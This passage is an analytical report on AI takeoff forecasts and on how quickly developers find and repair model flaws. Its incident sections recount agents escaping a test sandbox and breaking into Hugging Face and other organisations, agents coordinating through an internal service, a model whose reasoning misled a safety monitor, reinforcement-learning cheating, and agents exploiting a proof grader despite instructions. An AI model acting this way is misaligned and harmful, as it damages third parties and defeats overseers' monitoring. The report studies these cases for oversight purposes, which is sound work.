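Kwa's model shows the same pattern in a different form. If uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), then uplift minus 1 is f ÷ (1 − f), which on Kwa's S-shaped curve grows exponentially for as long as effective compute does. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, it doubles about every nine months. Much of the disagreement between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2032 therefore depends on whether the gain from AI doubles every five months or every nine.

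The August version also simulates the leading model's training run, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company trains a model with it. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this made takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasters had previously left out retraining time, and they warned that they might have missed other similar delays. To allow for this, Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that some unknown delay would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months. Lifland, however, now assumed that AI's research taste improves somewhat faster, because of a research taste evaluation that P-Zero Research was about to publish.

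Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as showing that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast in the group, had given less than a 4% chance in August of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers substantially slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

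They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
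| Use a simple model by Davidson, if software progress can feed on itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates look close together, but most of the methods rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own data or both, so an error in either source would move several dates at once. METR would not have been surprised by a total progress multiple as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that gain, it would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24.

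The February 2027 date has another weakness. The forecasters got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match the new evidence. Since a speedup that large was rare in their August forecasts, the remaining simulations had unusual combinations of inputs. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no strong conclusion. The model is therefore weak evidence for an exact month, although its error is good evidence that the earlier forecasts were too slow.

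### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra went further than the AI Futures Project's main forecast. METR had found an acceleration, and Cotra wrote in early November that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Compounding can produce such a short time. Suppose the company's pace of progress took 12 months to double, and each further doubling requires the same amount of progress. The company now moves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. All the later doublings together fit within 12 months, no matter how many there are. But if ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, as in Lifland's middle case for research taste, three more doublings take over four years.

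In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence, Christiano meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen and giving a personal judgement.

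Other forecasters reacted more cautiously to the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". Mowshowitz also asked why people had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. If forecasters had been ignoring those statements, part of the sudden change in November reflects that neglect.

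Davidson separates two claims that are easy to run together. AI might soon do all AI research, and progress might then keep accelerating without more chips. METR's report persuaded Davidson that full automation was much closer, but only moderately raised the chance of an explosion. Each link in the feedback loop has to be strong enough:

- More capable AI has to supply much more research labour. Recent evidence for this is strong, because a moderate rise on the capabilities index came with a large rise in labour.
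- More labour has to produce more total research effort even if computing power stays the same. Davidson changed this estimate only slightly, since a shortage of experiments could still hold research back at higher speeds.
- More research effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson became somewhat more optimistic about this, because reinforcement learning had recently made progress easier than expected.

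People who doubt that AI caused the recent speedup should still count it as evidence for the last link. If Anthropic progressed faster without much help from AI, then ordinary research effort must have been more productive than they thought. Davidson still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the forecasts with data on everyday work. It reports that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The AI 2027 scenario overestimates task length by a factor of more than 110 for both companies. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

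This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizon, including the first version of the AI Futures Model. It matters less for Cotra's argument, which starts from how fast Anthropic's models improve. AI can speed up a team considerably by doing many short tasks while people plan the project. But an AI that replaces every researcher has to manage long projects by itself, so Naam's data are a good reason to doubt the earliest dates for full automation.

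### Days needed for one past year of progress

The forecasts are easier to compare when each is converted into the number of days it would take to make as much progress as a company used to make in a year. That number is 365 divided by the progress multiple.

Some of the models give a software speedup, which has to be converted into a multiple of overall progress. Forethought's model assumes that software supplies half of past progress and that computing power stays fixed, so an eightfold software speedup gives a progress multiple of 4. Forethought reads AI 2027 as giving a fivefold software speedup from a superhuman coder, which becomes 2.5 by the same rule.

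The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Christiano give times to milestones instead of speeds, so for them the table assumes that reaching superintelligence takes roughly six years of progress at the past rate. Forethought, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, says six years of progress would take AI researchers from the level of top experts to somewhat beyond the AI Futures Project's bar for superintelligence. An Automated Coder starts from a lower level, which partly offsets that higher endpoint. If four years of progress were enough, the 61 days in the table would become 91.

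| Source | Case | Progress multiple | Days for one past year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, simpler model | Average until 2035, software only, compared with January 2026 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 770 to 330 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI's contribution alone, November 2026 | 1.7 | 215 |
| AI 2027 | Arrival of a superhuman coder | 2.5 | 146 |
| Forethought | First day of full automation, middle value | 4 | 91 |
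| Forethought | First day of full automation, whole range | 1 to 16 | 365 to 23 |
| Forethought | Fastest year, about 60% likely | 3 or more | 122 or fewer |
| Forethought | Fastest year, about 20% likely | 10 or more | 37 or fewer |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder to superintelligence in under 3 years, 60% likely according to Lifland | Over 2 | Under 183 |
| AI Futures Project | The same step in under 1 year, 30% likely according to Lifland | Over 6 | Under 61 |
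| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds | 6 or more | 61 or fewer |
| Patel, interview with Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, about one-third likely | 6 or more | 61 or fewer |

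## Steps that AI cannot shorten in proportion

A company that makes progress six times as fast will not necessarily produce new models six times as often. AI can speed up coding and the analysis of experiments, but a training run, a delivery of chips or a safety review may take as long as before. The time from one model to the next is therefore

**interval = fixed part + shrinkable part ÷ speed-up**

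Suppose a company spends 90 days training each model and another 90 days on research that has to come first. If the research becomes ten times as fast, the time between new models falls from 180 days to 99, so they arrive about 1.8 times as often. However fast the research gets, the time between models stays above 90 days.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. In practice, staff can improve software for the next model while the current one trains, and a company with enough chips can train two models at once. The time between new models can therefore be shorter than a training run.

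Delays that AI cannot shorten in proportion can still change for other reasons. Some are physical, but a company can shorten others by spending more money, and some last only as long as managers choose to wait.

### Training runs

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the best public estimate of how long it takes to train a leading model, about three months, but it dates from March 2025. Frontier releases were then one to two years apart, so training took up a small part of the interval. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came out only 63 days apart, so the length of a training run now matters much more.

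Training runs last as long as they do mainly for economic reasons. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes their length as a compromise between the value of finishing early and the current and expected price of computing power. If models go out of date within weeks, a company has a strong reason to finish sooner. There is also a physical limit, because a company can shorten a run only if it can divide the work among enough chips. If it can't, Forethought warns, retraining could cause much longer delays.

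Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the delay. A company can improve a model without a long training run by fine-tuning it briefly, writing better prompts or building better software around it. Researchers might also learn to modify parts of an existing model directly, or move to a kind of AI that needs less training. A company that still has to train from scratch can use better algorithms to shorten the run. In one example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company uses a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model larger.

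Shortening runs in this way uses up some of the software progress. In Forethought's middle case, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, so it uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In a much more explosive case, where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, so retraining slows the fastest takeoffs the most.

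If each run takes k times as long as the last, and k is below 1, the total time for any number of runs stays below

**total training time = first run ÷ (1 − k)**

If the first training run takes two months, Eth and Davidson calculate 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

Forethought also simulated a company that suddenly automates all its research while its training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass in the model before capabilities become infinite. A real company would hit some other limit first, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the individual figures.

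| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes takeoff 2 to 3.5 times as long in the simulation, and 20% longer in the first calculation. The first calculation assumes that the company has been shortening its training runs for years as AI gradually took over the research. Anthropic has sped up well before full automation, which fits that gradual assumption better but doesn't show that its runs have become shorter. The simulation leaves out improvements that don't need retraining, and these could make takeoff faster.

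Training runs probably can't keep getting shorter forever. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord expects them to reach a minimum length and shows that growth to infinity in a finite time is then impossible. Even without a minimum, such growth would require runs to shorten fast enough that their total length stays finite. If they take 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days and keep halving, they all fit within 120 days. If the nth run takes 60/n days (60, 30, 20, 15 and so on), the total grows without limit. But a minimum run length limits only how many models a company can train in a year, and each model can still be a bigger advance than the last.

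### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) sets out the resulting objection to an intelligence explosion. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need more experiments to find new ones. AI can design better experiments, but once they are as informative as possible, progress slows unless the company gets more chips.

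Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had made a more precise version of this argument for Epoch AI, using an economic formula in which labour and computing power can be complements. Complements are inputs that are useful only in combination, so a shortage of one holds back the other. If both inputs start with equal weight, the formula is

**research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

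The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort beyond a certain limit. If it equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra and Redwood Research use.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the paper measures how far the companies shifted from staff towards chips. The estimate is 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

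They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. An experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive as those models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

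The table shows how much the answer matters, assuming fixed computing power and no crowding when many researchers work in parallel.

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Research speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw computing power) | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 |

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, each covering one company for one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of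 training runs should not have changed the result.

Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will happen in large models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size predicts well enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size experiment. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also remove bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the important results are in. Even so, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r, the returns to software research, from about 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

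Some later research suggests that small experiments miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale need the most computing power to find and test. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that work better as training runs grow. If so, some of the past progress credited to researchers depended on a growing supply of chips. Ho also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress almost tenfold, and that most of this progress may come from better data.

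Anthropic's recent speedup is evidence against a σ near zero, unless Tadepalli is right that the company's computing power for experiments grew faster too. But if σ is only a little below 1, a tenfold rise in labour can produce a large speedup before the ceiling matters. A doubling of the pace of progress is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a hundred times the labour.

Some models of takeoff don't address whether a shortage of experiments would limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour, and notes that a shortage of experiments could still prevent an intelligence explosion under conditions its model doesn't cover.

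### Chips, outside tests and human approval

The limit on experiments is partly economic, since a company can buy chips or move them from serving customers to research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole because others still hold much of the world's AI computing power. Within a few years the two companies may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more on total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so accelerating further would require dramatic economic changes. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the limit is physical for any company trying to train a successor within months.

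Data can also slow AI progress. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts for examples and by having AI reproduce software that people wrote. Neither method works as well once AI is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that AI would have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Reinforcement learning already produces some data that is better than what humans produce.

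Tests outside the company have no typical length. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person can finish a month-long software project in three days, so testing it on such projects need not take a month. But if the project depends on customers' replies, a laboratory measurement or the effects of using a product for a month, a faster agent does not shorten that wait. The company can still choose to release the model before the test is over.

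A company can mostly choose how long human approval takes. Before letting a model work on its successor, the company could wait for a 24-hour internal check, like Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, or for an outside review that takes months, like METR's. A review of a given depth has a minimum length because people can read and discuss only so much in a day, but the company decides how deep the review should be. Human approval is the easiest of the fixed parts to cut when a competitor is close behind.

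### Naam's case against an explosion

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, whose strength depends on how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes more capable. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that would weaken it, including too few people for the tasks AI can't do and too few chips for experiments or training.

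*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Naam expects each further gain in capability to speed up research by less, and faster progress to require exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, and argued in a later post that large teams of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Naam called for better data and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

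METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks later, contradicts Naam's claim that there was no acceleration, at least for one leading company. Mowshowitz also takes it as evidence against strong diminishing returns, though much of METR's data is not public.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a more moderate sceptical case in November. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

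Smith also quotes Dwarkesh Patel's opposing argument that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at. In both fields, AI can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. This comparison works best for research that gives quick results. A computer can check many proofs in minutes, but some ideas about training can only be tested with a large, expensive training run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

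METR's evidence does not refute Naam's main claim. AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace by taking over much of the routine work, and the gains could still shrink as the remaining work gets harder. Naam estimates whether progress can keep accelerating by itself, but the time available to fix a flaw depends on how fast progress already is. If Anthropic's pace doubled and then stayed there, people would have less time to fix mistakes than they had in 2025, even if Naam is right about the explosion. Naam, too, expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

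### More frequent models or larger steps

Whether a company turns faster research into more frequent models or larger steps affects how well people can correct mistakes, but the usual measure of speed can't distinguish between the two:

**doubling time = interval between models ÷ number of doublings per model**

Suppose one company finishes a model every 60 days that is one doubling better than the last, and another finishes a model every 120 days that is two doublings better. Both have a doubling time of 60 days. Each finds a flaw in its current model and needs 100 days to repair it. For simplicity, each new model inherits the flaw on the day it is finished.

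Both companies finish a repaired model on day 120. This is the second company's next model, but the first company also finished one on day 60, before its repair was ready, and has used that flawed model for 60 days. That model could have spread the flaw, for example by generating training data. Staff could also have used it to understand the flaw while the model was only one doubling more capable.

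If the repair takes 130 days, both companies miss day 120. The first can use the repair on day 180, while the second must wait until day 240, with the flaw now in a model two doublings more capable. Larger steps leave more time before the first deadline but make the consequences of missing it worse.

Larger steps also give people less warning. In his Forethought paper, Ord argues that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power. A test that worked on the last model may fail on one that is much better at recognising tests. With smaller steps, staff can compare each model with a similar earlier one, but they have to do so more often. If a company has a new model every 20 days and reviews each one for ten days, its reviewers are busy half the time, and managers may be tempted to shorten the review.

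A company can take a larger step without speeding up its research. Todd suggested that Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of computing power. The model's price was about five times higher, which could mean it was about five times larger.

Whether a company takes frequent small steps or fewer large ones also depends on how much of the time between models is fixed. Long training runs and thorough reviews favour larger steps, because a company has to repeat them for every model. Competition favours shorter intervals, since a model that takes months to finish may be out of date when it is released. A company can also avoid most of the training delay by post-training several versions of one pre-trained network, but a grading fault could then reach several versions before the next pre-training run ends.

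## How long it takes to find, diagnose and repair a flaw

A developer that trains a new model every two months can still keep a flaw out of the next model if staff find and repair it quickly enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates about their own failures to time the stages of that work. The shortest case took five days from start to finish, and in the longest, the flaw went unnoticed for more than six months.

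### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days and had realized by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

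OpenAI repaired this flaw before it understood the cause. It restored an old version of the model, which requires no diagnosis as long as the old version is sound. In an early assessment published on 2 May, OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

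OpenAI could have avoided the problem. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

### A month of degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says that the decline first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August. Anthropic's notice, quoted in Willison (2025), says that this bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers until 4 September, with a growing impact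 from 29 August. According to InfoQ, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

Anthropic opened an investigation in about the first week of September, roughly four weeks after the first bug appeared, and then fixed that bug within days. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records that staff had identified and mitigated all the root causes by 12 September. They closed the incident on 17 September.

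The bugs overlapped in time, and Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, so similar complaints could have different causes. But all three bugs were in the serving systems, not the models' weights, so Anthropic didn't have to retrain anything.

### Warnings that did not stop OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that should have had no internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May.

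On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a security flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both kinds of activity, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant it was.

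According to OpenAI's technical report, a second warning came a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. After finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, staff rebuilt it and brought it back online early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again 47 hours later, by a different route.

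The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and staff began to stop the test runs within six hours. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Stopping the tests took hours once OpenAI decided to do it, but OpenAI made that decision about 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert.

By then, the internal research model that did most of the damage had learned the behaviour. It had trained while agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. The early-July repair closed the known security holes but did not reduce the model's tendency to look for new ones.

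OpenAI reacted much faster in a smaller incident in mid-June. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German wiki while exchanging answers during a web-search task. Agent activity there fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says staff began to review transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. An outside partner had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left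 the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search also missed a case, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. By the time Anthropic found out, it had released several newer models, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

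The first diagnosis was also wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim on 9 September. Its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when the signs of a real target were clearer, but stopped when they were unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

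The most encouraging finding from July was that an internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. In most of the replays it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. After 48 days of work, Anthropic had not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### The intervals compared

The table counts days from when each flaw took effect. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible interval.

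| Flaw | Took effect | Noticed | Understood | Repaired or contained | Longest stage before containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | 27 April (day 3) | 2 May, early assessment (day 8) | 29 April (day 5) | Finding: 3 days |
| Degraded Claude answers, 2025 | 5 August | First week of September (about day 27 to 30) | 12 September (day 38) | First bug 4 September (day 30), all three by 12 September (day 38) | Finding: about 4 weeks |
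| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 12 May | About 26 May (day 14) | 20 July (day 69), full account 26 August (day 106) | 19 to 29 July (day 68 to 78) | Deciding: about 54 days |
| Claude break-ins found in July 2026 | April | 23 July (day 84 to 113) | 9 September, in part (day 132 to 161) | Tests stopped 23 July (day 84 to 113) | Finding: about 3 to 4 months |
| Claude break-in found in August 2026 | January | August (day 182 to 242) | Only a preliminary assessment by 9 September | Tests already stopped on 23 July | Finding: 6 to 8 months |

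Finding the flaw was the slowest step in every case except OpenAI's, where people saw the problem early but did not act on it. Once staff decided to contain the problem, they did so quickly in all five cases. But the last column makes the developers look better than it should, because stopping a test protects outsiders without changing the model. By September, Anthropic had only made its newer models less likely to behave this way.

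### Why hidden flaws take longer

A flaw comes to light sooner if it appears often and if the people who see it recognise it. In a simple model where each use of the AI is independent,

**average time to find = 1 ÷ (uses per day × share of uses that show the flaw × chance that someone notices)**

Suppose a model does 2,000 tasks a day. If a flaw appears in one task out of 20 and users notice it half the time, they will notice it 50 times a day, and the first report should come within the hour. In the same model, a flaw that appears in one task out of 20,000 and is visible only in the transcript would take an average of 500 days to find if staff read one transcript in 50. Reading five times as many transcripts would reduce this to 100 days, which is still longer than the 63 days between the releases of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

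GPT-4o's flattery was close to the first case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and flattery is visible in the answer itself. Claude's break-ins were closer to the second. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had attacked a real organisation. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,000 for a 50% chance. The runs were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

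AI tools can read far more transcripts than people can, but a model's own reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. (Another new monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.)

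People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers sometimes rejected accurate flags on faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A rare, ambiguous flaw is easier to dismiss than one that thousands of users are complaining about, so deciding to fix a hidden flaw can also take longer.

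### Flaws missing from the table

The table includes only flaws that somebody found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a company introduces a batch of flaws on one day, and half take 10 days to find while the other half take 300. A list compiled after 100 days would include only the first half and give an average of 10 days, when the true average is 155. Flaws that are never found would be missing from a list compiled at any date.

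Chance also played a large part in Anthropic's intervals. The company began its search because OpenAI had an accident, not because its own monitoring raised an alarm. If OpenAI had contained its agents in May, the April break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many similar break-ins, but not much evidence about flaws that leave no signs of internet access, such as a model overstating its test results.

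The table is also biased in the other direction, because companies have little reason to publicise a flaw they fixed within days. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning and discarded three days of training. It disclosed this only at the end of August. If quick repairs like this are common, the typical flaw takes less time to find and fix than the table suggests. But the slowest cases are still the most likely to be missing from the table and the most likely to reach a successor.

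### A cheating method that spread in 27 minutes

A Google DeepMind experiment showed how quickly a flaw can spread when AI systems share their work. In the experiment, which The Next Web described in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board and send each other direct messages. A shared library stored every proof that the automatic grader accepted. The researchers wanted to study collaboration and had told the agents not to cheat.

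The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately, and then one of them found a gap in the grader. An agent could redefine the symbols in a theorem, without changing its text, so that a hard conjecture became trivially true. The grader accepted the result and the system copied it into the library, where other agents worked out the method. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

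Clark gives the share of agents that responded in each way:

- 9% used the exploit despite their instructions.
- 5% held back at first and then joined in.
- 24% objected, for instance by warning other agents, filing bug reports or refusing to continue.
- 62% never noticed.

The agents could send complaints through a feedback channel, but the researchers read them only after the run. Some agents had found and diagnosed the flaw, and a few had proposed patches, while the people who could have stopped the run did not know the flaw existed.

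Even an attentive team might have been too slow. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In DeepMind's experiment, all the problems would have been gone by then.

The 27 minutes is not a reliable guide to typical speed. Each problem locked as soon as any agent submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents lost out by waiting, and some switched to cheating for that reason. The spread ended when the problems ran out, so nobody knows how many agents would eventually have cheated. The exploit also spread through shared files rather than training. But if the developer had been collecting accepted proofs as training data, 34 of the 71 would have been fraudulent before anyone had read a complaint.

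It can also be hard to tell whether a method spread from one agent or several found it independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments that plant a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Removing the first cheater and everything it wrote would not have stopped them, so a repair also has to close the gap in the grader.

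### Outside evaluations and government access

Outside reviewers can catch errors in a developer's own diagnosis, but their reviews add weeks. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of OpenAI's agents on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. METR's review of the Claude break-ins has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR's broader assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks.

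Agreeing on access also takes time. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was in talks with METR, and reported a signed agreement on 9 September, 41 days later. Eight more weeks would take the review into early November, more than three months after Anthropic found the first incidents. However, preparing for the review led Anthropic to discover the January break-in before the review began.

Governments can test some models before the public gets them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not specify how many days of early access the institute would get. A government tester with access to Mythos Preview from its first day of wide internal use would have had 42 days before the limited release. That is longer than Anthropic needed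 to find the bugs of 2025, but about half the minimum time it took to find the April break-ins.

Government testers can also find problems after release. On 4 August 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

### Deadlines to report and deadlines to repair

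California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a number of days.

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | When the clock starts |
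|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
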